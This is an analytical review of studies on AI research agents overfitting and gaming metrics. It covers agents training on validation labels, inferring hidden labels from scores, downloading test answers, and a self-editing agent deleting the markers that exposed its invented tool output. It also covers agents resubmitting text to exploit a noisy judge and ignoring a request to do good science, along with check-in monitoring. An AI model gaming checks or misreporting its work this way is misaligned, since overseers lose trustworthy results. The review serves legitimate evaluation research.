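The first agent, the explorer, could submit a model and see its exact validation score but had no access to the validation examples. Its neutral instructions told it to try a range of approaches and use the metric to choose among them. It made as many as several hundred attempts per task. On all eight tasks, its validation and held-out scores stayed close throughout.

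Each time the explorer set a new best score, a second agent read its logs and code and described the method in at most 32 tokens, and software cut off anything longer. A third agent, with no memory of the earlier work, received only this description and the training data. It had to build the model without tuning it or seeing any validation scores. The researchers counted the attempt as a success if the explorer's validation score was no more than 5% better, in relative terms, than the new model's. The third agent succeeded for 38 of 41 results, and allowing 64 tokens gave the same total.

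The descriptions used dense shorthand to list settings such as the number of layers, the optimizer and the learning rate. In one language-modeling run, the explorer had made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. Models rebuilt from descriptions as short as 16 tokens performed as well as the original. At 8 tokens, performance was much worse because the description no longer had room for the batch size and two details of the architecture.

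Much of the third agent's performance comes from its general knowledge, since it can implement an optimizer given only the name. To measure how much, the researchers also gave it a blank description on six of the tasks. It then did about as well as the explorer's first attempt but fell well short of the explorer's later results, so it needed the descriptions to reproduce the later gains.

However, the 5% margin is too generous for some tasks. On the film reviews, a blank description led to 91.1% accuracy on held-out data, and the best models in a later experiment reached about 94%, so the gap is within the margin. The census task has the same problem, with 79.2% from a blank description and about 82% at best. Success on those two tasks is therefore weak evidence. The gene-expression task is a harder test, because a blank description led to 61.8% and the best models reached about 75%.

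The mathematical guarantee is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, a 32-token description leaves a margin of error of about 20 points. The guarantee applies to the rebuilt model, not to the explorer's own. The observed held-out scores are better evidence than this guarantee.

### One bit per attempt

In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues ran each task three times with exact scores and three times with the explorer limited to the yes-or-no replies of their one-bit Ladder.

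On all eight tasks, the explorers with one-bit replies matched or slightly outperformed those with exact scores on held-out data. On the five classification tasks, validation and held-out accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. The agents apparently had little use for the exact scores because they were choosing among quite different methods, and a yes or no was enough to tell the good ones from the bad. A loop that improves one method through many tiny gains might lose more from one-bit replies.

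### When agents can read the validation data

The same agents overfit severely when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and labels and told them to maximize validation accuracy at all costs. On several tasks, the researchers also made memorization easier. For example, they cut the CIFAR-10 validation set from 5,000 images to 200, a tenth of them mislabeled.

On every task, explorers found the obvious shortcut of training on the validation data. Some mixed it into the training set, and others fine-tuned a finished model on it. At 38 of 102 checkpoints (recorded when an explorer set a new best score), the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Typically, the two scores rose together until the explorer began training on validation examples. The validation score then kept rising while the held-out score stalled or fell.

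The researchers then tried to rebuild these results, this time from descriptions of up to 128 tokens. They treated a checkpoint as suspect if its validation score was more than 5% better than the rebuilt model's. This flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints, a sensitivity of 100%. It cleared 58 of the other 64, a specificity of 91%. The method needs no held-out data, so it could be useful where such data is scarce, though each check requires training another model.

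The perfect sensitivity comes from easy cases, in which the agents were openly training on the answers and the gaps were large. Slight overfitting might go undetected. Any trick that works on the training data and can be described in a few words, such as favoring the most common answer, would also go undetected.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) reports an even clearer case of overfitting, in which the agent built the measure itself. The agent had to estimate an AI model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from the model's results on 32 of them. It had the results of six models and could choose which 32 tasks to use and how to turn the results into an estimate. The researchers scored each method by fitting it to five of the models and measuring its error on the sixth, repeating this with each model left out in turn.

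Over 34 methods, the agent's average error on six models with known scores fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error went from 3.90 points to 4.00. The agent had found a way to reproduce the known scores almost exactly without improving its estimate for a new model. In a research loop that adopted this measure, the low error on the known scores would have made it look reliable. The held-out figures are imprecise because they come from one model, but the 0.01 error clearly would not have carried over to new models.

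### Claude and Codex on recitation data

In the first Quran-verse study by Askarbekuly and colleagues, Codex memorized answers, but Claude Code, given the same instructions, did not. Scores in these studies are the sum of three errors: identifying the wrong verses, dividing the transcript wrongly between verses, and failing to reject recordings that aren't recitation. Lower is better, and a program that does nothing scores 2. Claude's programs averaged 0.078 and Codex's 0.007, but the study had no held-out set for checking how much of that difference was real.

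In the second study, the researchers let the agents optimize on 151 recordings and held out 107. They wrote down their predictions beforehand. Their main prediction was that Codex's scores would get much worse on the held-out recordings. Each agent had three runs.

| Run | Optimized recordings | Held-out recordings | Held-out, without the rejection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
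| Claude 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

The average gap between the two sets was 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude, which matches the prediction, but almost all of the difference comes from one recording. The held-out set had only two recordings that weren't recitation, so missing one of them added 0.5 to the score of the second Codex run. Without that error, Codex's average gap would be about 0.065, close to Claude's.

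Codex's programs were also better at the main task. Excluding the rejection error, their error averaged 0.085 on held-out recordings, compared with 0.121 for Claude's. In two of the Codex runs, the error was about ten times lower on the optimized recordings than on new ones. That extra optimization was mostly wasted, but it did no visible harm. With three runs each, the ranking of the two agents is uncertain. The table does show that a large gap doesn't imply a poor result, so the agent with the smallest gap isn't necessarily the one to use.

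The best program scored 0.079 on the held-out recordings and has since replaced the company's hand-built one, which scored 0.760 on the same recordings. The researchers call this roughly a tenfold improvement, but 0.5 of the old program's score again comes from a single missed rejection, and without it the improvement is about threefold. The researchers also used the held-out scores to pick the best program, so its 0.079 is probably a little optimistic.

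### Why the studies disagree

Most of these studies cover one system or a few tasks. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary runs more broadly. Six agents based on GPT-5.4 each worked on 18 machine-learning research problems three times, making 324 runs of 100 steps each. The agents saw only validation scores. At the end of each run, the benchmark's software chose the version with the best validation score and tested it once on held-out data.

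For most of the problems, Zou and colleagues measure improvement as a fraction of the distance between the worst and best possible scores. The agents' average improvement on the test was between 0.13 and 0.19, and the average gap between validation and test improvement was between 0.025 and 0.045. Depending on the agent, the gap was 13% to 30% as large as the improvement. The gaps are absolute differences, so a run that did better on the test than in validation counts the same as one that did worse. They therefore include ordinary noise and can't be used to tell how much of the gap was overfitting. Agents with larger gaps didn't reliably do better or worse on the test.

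The results fit together better when the studies are sorted by what the agent could see.

| Study | What the agent saw of the scoring data | Who computed the score | Result on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toledo and colleagues | All of it | The agent's own code | AIDE leveled off, then slipped |
| *cua-speedrun* | All of it | Outside software | No improvement |
| Bertran and colleagues, stress test | All of it | Outside software | Much worse at 38 of 102 checkpoints |
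| Bertran and colleagues, main experiments | Scores only | Outside software | Close to validation |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues, with protocol | Scores only | Outside software | Improved for 72 hours |
| Zou and colleagues | Scores only | Outside software | Moderate gaps in both directions |

Access to the data looks like the most important difference. An agent that can read the examples can train on them or write down their answers. An agent that sees only scores has to extract the same information slowly, through repeated submissions, and these agents showed no sign of trying to do this.

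Hiding the data isn't enough to prevent overfitting when the dataset is very small. Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops, for example, ended with badly inflated scores when they selected on only 16 questions. Bertran and colleagues found almost no overfitting, but their main experiments used at least 5,000 examples, so chance had far less influence on which model was selected. Their result shouldn't be extended to loops with a few dozen examples.

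The effect of the prompt is harder to isolate because the stress test combined an aggressive prompt with full access to the data. But Codex memorized answers in the first recitation study without being told to win at all costs, so an aggressive prompt isn't necessary for this behavior. Claude received the same instructions as Codex and stopped early, but Claude agents trained on validation data in the stress test, so a model's restraint under one prompt is weak evidence that it will show restraint under another.

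A longer search seems to magnify any weakness in the scoring. With hidden data and consistent scoring, agents ran for 72 hours or several hundred attempts without a visible decline. When an agent scored its own programs, the extra time was wasted. In the first recitation study, Codex was only modestly ahead of Claude after 13 experiments, around the point when Claude stopped. Codex gained the rest of its tenfold lead in later experiments, largely by memorizing answers.

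### What a held-out set from the same source can't detect

In all of these studies, the held-out data came from much the same source as the data that guided the search. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) shows that improvements can shrink on data from a different year. Coding agents improved a prediction program using flight data from 2006, and the researchers first tested the results on other flights from 2006. When they ran the same programs on flights from 2007, only about a third of the improvement remained.

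The starting program scored 0.7175 on the 2007 flights and 0.7148 on the 2006 flights, so the 2007 flights weren't simply harder to predict. Most of the agents' gains were specific to 2006. Among runs with the same agent and model, the correlation between the rankings for the two years was only 0.38, so the best program for 2006 was often not the best for 2007. The researchers didn't test why the gains shrank. A random split of one year's data couldn't have revealed the problem, because both parts would share whatever was unusual about that year.

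In some runs in this study, the agent broke the rules by training on the evaluation labels, and those runs stayed at the top of the ranking in 2007. The researchers think the extra data may have helped because it was more recent. A good score on new data therefore doesn't prove that an agent followed the rules.

A held-out set also has any flaw that is in the metric or the labels, so shortcuts that exploit such a flaw can go undetected. The set is held out only if the agent can't find the answers elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine-learning research, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. They examined the code by hand and found problems with five of the 11.

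In the worst case, the agent downloaded the test answers for a task about financial reports from a public repository and built a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, while the best published result was 0.78. On a task about what pronouns refer to, it trained on public examples that were also the benchmark's test set. For a programming task, it used an existing model that had probably seen the test problems in training. The other two cases were milder, since the agent had only picked models already trained on very similar tasks. The researchers had to read the code to tell these five results from the six clean ones, because both groups' scores looked like successes.

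## Logs of long research runs: gaming and changing the metric

A held-out test can show that an agent's gain was false, but not how the agent produced it. To find that out, people have to read the agent's code, submissions, notes and scores. Several teams have done this for runs lasting from a few hours to twelve weeks. They found agents gaming metrics that people had tried to protect, and also agents replacing a useless metric with better ones.

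### Nine agents working for one score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only the error-prone labels of a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

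The weak teacher and the strong student were small open Qwen models, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The metric was performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.23. A student that gets 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97, and one that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

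Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The comparison isn't quite even, because the agents could invent methods and worked far more hours than two people can in a week. Each agent started from a different suggested direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same experiment, notes that agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas, but still reached almost three times the human result.

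As a precaution, the researchers removed all labels from the agents' workspaces. To get a score, an agent had to send its predictions to an outside service, which returned only the PGR. In the held-out tests described in the previous section, agents under similar conditions showed almost no overfitting.

### Gaming a score without seeing the labels

These agents gamed the score anyway, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some found patterns in the math and coding datasets that went with the right answers but had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. Some relied on lucky reruns. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, used the best one to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. Others inferred a few hidden labels from how the score changed with their submissions.

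Agents also bypassed the intended method. In the coding task, the student was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, but agents ran the programs to find out. Their answers were right but didn't help with the research problem of what to do when nobody can check the answers.

Some of these agents used repeated submissions to infer the labels, whereas the agents that Bertran and colleagues limited to scores in an earlier experiment showed no sign of doing so. The two experiments used different tasks and instructions, so it is unclear why the results differed. Hiding labels evidently makes this kind of gaming harder but does not always prevent it.

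The agents could request as many scores as they liked. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this turned their test set into a validation set, and the 0.97 is the best of many attempts. But chance alone could hardly explain it. If the accuracy of one method varies between reruns with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 100 reruns will be about 2.5 points above the average. With a gap of 20 points between teacher and ceiling, that adds about 0.13 to the PGR, which is enough to put the wrong method first but far too little to raise the PGR from 0.23 to 0.97.

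Limiting the number of submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. At any limit that left the agents able to do research, they rationed their submissions and gamed the score in the same ways. One likely reason is that a cap restricts only what agents learn from the score. An agent can still find a shortcut by studying the data, or run a program to see whether it works, without submitting anything.

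The researchers also checked the methods themselves for overfitting, reasoning that an overfitted method would accumulate special tricks. The methods became more complicated early in the run, but later the PGR kept rising while their complexity hardly changed. This is only mildly reassuring, because choosing a lucky seed can raise the score without making the method more complicated. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries, which required people to read the methods as well as the scores.

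### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

A better test is to try a method on a problem that played no part in its development. The researchers took two methods that the agents had developed on chat data and applied them to math and coding, changing the settings but not the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still about twice the best human-tuned result. The second method reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

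This is good evidence that the best method contains a real idea, because a method built on chat data can't have relied on shortcuts in the math data. Each dataset also came with a second test set that was harder or from a different source, but results on those sets would have been weaker evidence, because the agents' shortcuts in math and coding worked there too.

The researchers then tried one method in Anthropic's production training system to improve the helpfulness of Claude Sonnet 4. The best version gained 0.5 points on held-out data, within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, so the result is weak evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

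The method estimates how much to trust each of the teacher's labels, partly by asking the strong model which reply it prefers. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they asked the wrong way, since they tried only a one-word choice between A and B. The gain didn't carry over to the production data on this first attempt, and whether it could is still unknown.

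Wen and colleagues conclude that agents are good at finding tricks specific to one dataset and one pair of models, and recommend giving the agents several datasets during the search. In a follow-up from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner have agents improve several safety benchmarks at once.

### Agents that control the evidence

Anthropic's agents at least had to send their predictions to a scorer that ran its own calculation. In other systems, the scorer relies on records that the agent's own code produces. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly edits its own program. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and archives the ones that work. It can start later rounds from any archived version, but is more likely to pick those that score well.

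The agent improved from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The researchers also tested the agents on the benchmark that was not used to evolve them.

| Evolved on | Tested on | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
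| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent that evolved on Polyglot, so most of its improvements were general. Much less of the Polyglot agent's improvement carried over to SWE-bench.

The same system gamed its metric when the researchers gave it a different goal. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes made up a tool's output without running the tool, such as by writing that all tests had passed when it hadn't run any. The researchers wanted the agent to stop doing this. Its program added markers to the record whenever it used a tool, so if the model's own text contained those markers, the model must have been imitating a tool. Each version worked on three tasks and received an average score from 0 to 2.

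Over 150 rounds, one version reached 1.67 by legitimate means, such as detecting and removing invented tool output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes because it had deleted the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent tool results, but the check could no longer detect them.

The agent never changed the checking code, which the researchers had hidden from it. They report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the agent could see that code, so hiding it probably helped. The check was still vulnerable because it depended on evidence from a program that the agent could rewrite. Protecting an evaluator therefore also means protecting the data that goes into it. The problem was easy to trace because the archive recorded every change that led to the perfect score.

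*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a direct successor, gives agents more freedom by letting them rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements as well as the program that does the task. The scoring stays fixed, and the main experiments also fix the rule for choosing which versions to build on. Some gains carried over to quite different tasks. An agent that had learned to write training goals for a robot that walks forward also wrote better ones for a robot that had to raise its body as high as possible. The median test score on the second task rose from 0.060 to 0.372 over five runs.

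The agents also built their own tools for measuring progress. One wrote a tracker that compared the average score of the last five versions with that of the five before. Another kept notes on a task in which it had to predict whether a conference would accept a paper. Version 55 was right 63% of the time and version 64 was right 61% of the time, but the agent noted that version 64 was better balanced, because version 55 accepted only a quarter of the papers. The agent then set targets for both accuracy and the share of papers to reject. The rejection target could influence what the agent tried next, but not its official score. Zhang and colleagues point out that keeping the test tasks hidden prevents leaks but doesn't stop agents from gaming the scores they train on.

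### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Metric drift is a change in the metric a system uses, or in what that metric measures, during or across runs. An agent's private target for rejecting papers is a small example. Larger examples appear in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, in which the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization, described three of its runs in August 2026.

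In each run, four to six Claude agents worked on the same task, usually for about 16 hours. They had a public metric for testing their own ideas. Whenever an agent submitted a finding, the system scored it on a separate held-out metric and posted the result on a leaderboard that all the agents could see. A run produced a couple of hundred submissions.

The first task was to teach a model artificial bundles of concepts. For example, a model that has learned the bundle of red, dog and triangle should be able to supply the third when it sees the other two. Leaderboard scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well, but a closer look at individual agents revealed problems. One stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor's. Another decided that the public metric was uninformative and began optimizing the held-out metric directly. A third decided that the held-out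 metric was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row to benefit from that noise.

The second task was to train a backdoor (a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input) into a model and make it survive further training without harming the model's other abilities. Nearly every submission scored so well that the metric couldn't distinguish good methods from better ones. The agents noticed this independently. They built harsher tests, used them to compare their methods, and eventually found a way to make backdoors survive the kind of further training the task specified. The researchers considered this by far the most successful of the three runs. When they repeated it with one fewer agent, the agents again concluded that the metric was saturated and built stronger tests.

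The third and loosest task was to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that the AI safety community had absorbed its opinions from Claude. A language model judged the post. The agents soon worked out that the judge gave different scores to the same text, so they resubmitted the post with few or no edits until it happened to get a higher score. After about 150 submissions, its content had barely changed.

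In that run, the judge's instructions stayed the same, but the leaderboard came to measure mostly how many times each agent had submitted. The best score from many identical submissions can, by luck, beat the score from a single submission of a better post.

The researchers intervened and asked the agents to do good science instead. This didn't work, apparently because the agents gave priority to their original instructions, which were to maximize the score. A second run with a different model, more time and no intervention had a similar outcome. The researchers also suggest that fixing the conclusion in advance may have encouraged the gaming, since a request to argue for one side could imply that misrepresentation was acceptable.

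### Asking agents what they are doing

The Arcadia researchers found many of these episodes through check-ins. They copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy what it was working on and why. A judge model then compared the agent's stated goal and behavior with what the researcher wanted. It gave a score of 0 if the agent was pursuing only the measurement and 100 if it was pursuing the intended result. The original agent never sees the questions and continues its run. Researchers can also do check-ins from old logs after a run has ended.

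The agents were often frank. In the first run, the researchers used drops in the check-in score to find the agents that were copying, using the held-out metric or exploiting noise. Check-ins also revealed good work that the researchers had missed. In the repeat of the blog-post run, which the researcher had written off, one agent restarted with an empty memory, stopped resubmitting old text and began collecting data from an online forum. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to optimizing for the score.

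A check-in is a self-report. The agent may lie, as the researchers acknowledge, or it may give a plausible explanation of its behavior that isn't the real cause. A question about goals can also prompt the agent to mention goals it wasn't acting on. The judge adds another source of error, and agents in this study exploited noise in a judge's scores. A low check-in score is therefore most useful for showing a person which part of the log to read, because the log records behavior such as ten near-identical submissions regardless of what the agent says about it.

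Logs get harder to read as a run goes on. In the backdoor run, the agents' descriptions of their work became so full of private shorthand that the researchers struggled to follow them. A person who can't follow the log may rely on the leaderboard instead, which in the first run made results look better than they were.

### What a few runs can establish

One log is enough to prove that a behavior is possible, and the logs show that agents have inferred hidden labels from scores and replaced a saturated metric without being asked. A log also records the order of events, which a final score can't. For example, the log of the backdoor run shows that the agents built their harsher tests after finding the official one useless, not after losing on it.

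Logs from a few runs are much weaker evidence of how often these behaviors occur. The backdoor agents built new tests in both runs. A behavior that occurs in 22% of runs would appear in both of two runs about 5% of the time, so this result is compatible with almost any rate above 22%. The two runs also shared a task, a research team and most of their setup. Arcadia presents its three cases as illustrations chosen from a larger set of runs, and memorable runs are more likely to be chosen.

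The Arcadia researchers think the backdoor run succeeded because its metric was useless, which left the agents free to pursue the purpose of the task. That may be right, but the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, it is easier to recognize a stronger attack on a backdoor than better evidence about a community's opinions. Rerunning the backdoor task with a metric on which the agents could still improve would be a fairer test of the explanation.

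### When replacing a metric helps

The agents in the backdoor run and the agent that switched to the held-out metric both abandoned a measure they considered uninformative. Their reasons don't explain why the results were so different. The results depended more on whether anything could still prove the agents wrong.

The backdoor agents replaced an easy test with harder ones of the same kind. If a new round of training removes the backdoor, the method has failed, no matter who designed the training. Such a test can reveal new weaknesses without hiding any that other tests have already exposed. The agents' tests may still be incomplete, so surviving them is weaker evidence than failing them. The agent that moved to the held-out metric may well have chosen the more accurate measure, but it used up the only score that could have revealed overfitting, and nothing on the leaderboard indicated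 this.

Iacob and colleagues provide some evidence on how to change a metric deliberately. Their system replaces its own evaluator only after a comparison on fixed labels, and then erases the old evaluator's scores. In a comparison run that kept those scores, the ranking of candidates hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 between the rankings before and after the change. A better metric therefore has little effect if old scores still determine which candidates lead.

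But fixed labels weren't enough to make an evaluator fair. A reviewer, which had evolved to match human decisions on papers, accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. So Iacob and colleagues also rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions. However, similar rates are correct only if the two kinds of paper are similarly good, and no human had judged the AI-written ones.

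The same gap affects the results for the agents that wrote papers. With evolving reviewers, the average acceptance rate across four AI reviewers rose from 21.8% to 38.8% at about the same cost. One of the four came from the evolving system itself. Of two reviewers from earlier work, one's acceptance rate rose from 12% to 43% and the other's from 1% to 2%. The evidence is stronger for programming tasks, where tests can check the solutions. An agent whose search also used an evolving code reviewer passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for one whose search relied on fixed evaluation.

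### Twelve weeks of book recommendations

An agent can also do harm by sticking to a metric that needs replacing. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* describes more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks on two systems that Amazon uses to recommend books. Both followed the pattern of Karpathy's autoresearch.

One of the systems sorts books into clusters within larger clusters, rather like the shelves and sections of a bookshop. The metric, weighted coherence, is based on how similar the books in a cluster are:

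weighted coherence = 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

L1 is the average similarity within the largest clusters, and L2 and L3 are the same measure for the two finer levels. The agent found that it could raise the score by creating more clusters, because books in smaller clusters are more alike. But the finest levels broke up into clusters of a single book, which are useless for browsing.

The team responded by restricting the number of levels and adding two more criteria, one for genre consistency within a cluster and one for typical cluster size. None of the 15 runs met all three targets at once. The team concluded that the targets conflict and dealt with the problem in a separate step after training. The agent had kept searching without suggesting that the targets might be incompatible. The 15 failures are reasonable evidence of a conflict but not proof, since all the runs used similar agents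 and the same basic method.

The team lists the locked evaluation code among its safeguards because, it argues, the agent couldn't inflate its score by gaming the metric. But the clusters of single books raised the score without any change to that code, so locking it doesn't rule out gaming.

In the other system, the agent did something useful that the metric didn't reward. This system places books in an abstract space, with books bought by the same people close together, but it could place only the 17% of books with enough purchase data. During an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed this gap and added a way to place the remaining books using their descriptions, which increased coverage 5.8-fold. Nobody had asked for this, and wider coverage tends to lower the official score. The agent was able to notice the gap because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data. Agents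 may therefore be better at finding problems that a metric misses when they also have other information.

### Offline scores and live customers

The official score for that second system was Recall@6. The system finds the six books nearest to each book a customer bought, and the score is how often the customer's next purchase is among them. Engineers had spent four weeks reaching 3.79%. The agents' best version reached 6.90%, which is 1.82 times as high.

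To check that figure, the team tested the same version on purchases from 11 different dates. It averaged 6.18%, with a spread of 0.28 points, so the improvement persisted but shrank to 1.63 times the engineers' result. Luck alone would put the best of 11 dates somewhat above the average, typically at about 6.6% if scores are normally distributed. The 6.90% peak is higher than that, as one might expect if the agents had also selected versions that suited that date.

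The team credits much of the gain to two helper agents, one that repaired code before each run and one that suggested a new direction when progress stalled. The best score rose from 4.17% with a single agent to 5.48% with the first helper and 6.90% with both. But the stages ran one after another, so the later ones also benefited from what the earlier ones had learned, and the team accepts that it can't fully separate this effect from that of the helpers.

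A larger uncertainty is whether customers will benefit. Recall@6 and weighted coherence are offline metrics, calculated from past data, so they can't measure how people would respond to different recommendations. If a customer would have loved a book but never saw it, recommending that book counts as a mistake. The team chose metrics that had tracked live results, but that relationship may weaken once an agent starts optimizing them. Teams usually check this with an A/B test, which shows different versions to different customers and compares what they do. Trials with customers were still under way when the team published its results.

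Other companies' systems connect the offline search to live tests in different ways. *AutoLR* (2026) describes an agent that improves recommendation models against fixed offline metrics. Ordinary software rather than a language model extracts the scores, and people decide which candidates go to an A/B test. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes a system in which one agent searches quickly using offline metrics, and a second agent chooses the most promising candidates and tests them on live traffic. The second agent adds the live results to the shared record of experiments and uses them in later choices.

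Returning live results to the loop lets the system discover when its offline metrics are misleading. But the live metric then helps choose the winner, so the winner's bias applies to live scores too. A fair estimate of the winner's benefit requires another live test on customers whose behavior did not influence the choice.

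## Outside checks of results that systems judged themselves

Real customers eventually use a recommendation system, but most research papers never get such a direct test. Developers of AI scientist systems often build in a judge instead, usually a language model that scores or ranks the system's output. Outsiders can check this judge by comparing its verdicts with their own or by repeating the measurements. In most cases so far, the system's verdict was more favorable than the outsiders' findings.

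### The AI Scientist's reviewer

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist and the automated reviewer that scores its papers. A language model writes five separate reviews, following the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It then acts as senior reviewer, reading all five and deciding whether to accept the paper.

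Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer by comparing its decisions on human-written papers with those made by ICLR, another leading conference. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: the accepted papers that the reviewer also accepted and the rejected papers that it also rejected. Guessing would score 50%. As a human benchmark, they used a 2021 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers.

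| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Accepted papers it turned down | Rejected papers it let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 66% | 52% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 17% | 45% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 | 66% | 17% | 52% |

The 2025 papers are a cleaner test because the model can't have seen the decisions on them in training. On those papers, the automated reviewer has the same balanced accuracy as the humans, but it errs towards accepting papers, while the humans err towards rejecting them. It rejects few good papers and accepts about half of the bad ones.

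Sakana AI, which led the project, states that the reviewer "matches human performance". This fairly describes its balanced accuracy, but in a research loop, wrongly accepting a paper does more harm than wrongly rejecting one, because the system can always write another. If one AI-written paper in 20 deserved acceptance and the error rates for 2025 still applied, only about 8% of the papers the automated reviewer accepted would deserve it, compared with 13% for human reviewers.

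The reviewer also beat the humans on the F1 score, by 0.67 to 0.49, but this comparison means little. F1 depends on the share of papers in the set that deserve acceptance, and the two sets differed. ICLR had accepted 44% of the papers in the 2025 set, so a program that accepted everything would have scored 0.61.

Lu and colleagues used the reviewer to compare versions of the AI Scientist, and found that scores rose with newer models and with more computation per paper. The papers may well have improved, because a lenient reviewer can still rank papers correctly. But they had validated the reviewer on papers written by humans, and part of the rise may reflect newer models' ability to make weak studies look sound. A reviewer who sees only the finished paper is also unlikely to notice earlier choices, such as AI Scientist-v2's use of test scores to select results.

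With the organizers' consent, the team also submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold. The other two scored below the threshold.

The workshop accepted about 70% of its papers, while the main conference accepted 32%. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, at least two would have been accepted 78% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the system matched the workshop's usual authors. People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, although they didn't edit the papers.

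The team withdrew the successful paper, as planned. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* acknowledges that the organizers therefore skipped their final review, in which they could still have rejected it. Jakob Macke, a machine-learning professor quoted by DW, said that not all scientists regard the paper as properly peer-reviewed. The team's own researchers thought that one of the three papers was good enough for the workshop, but that none was good enough for the main conference.

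### Ratings from a tournament

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, proposes scientific hypotheses and ranks them in a tournament. A language model compares two hypotheses at a time, and the system converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, a method from chess. Under the standard formula, a hypothesis with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its comparisons. The ratings are relative, so one hypothesis will rank first even if all of them are wrong.

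Google's researchers checked the ratings against GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. This is good evidence that the judge can recognize right answers to exam questions, but weaker evidence that it can assess new hypotheses, for which nobody has the answer yet. In a small comparison covering 11 research goals, experts tended to prefer the co-scientist's outputs to those of other models. Laboratory experiments also supported several of its hypotheses, including some about drugs for leukemia. But people chose which hypotheses to test, so these successes don't show whether higher-rated hypotheses are more likely to succeed in the laboratory.

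Language models may be especially unreliable judges of novelty. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) reports that small changes to the evaluation setup can produce very different verdicts. Averaging over many comparisons in a tournament reduces random error but would not remove any bias from the setup.

### Reading the paper and checking the files

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how much a reviewer misses by reading only the paper. In a test setup called ResearchArena, three agents wrote papers in 13 areas of computer science. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (K2.5). Each made three attempts per area, producing 117 papers in total at about $9 each.

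An existing AI tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, scored every paper from 0 to 10 based only on its text. The three agents then reviewed all the papers, including their own, with read-only access to the code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers jointly inspected each paper and its files.

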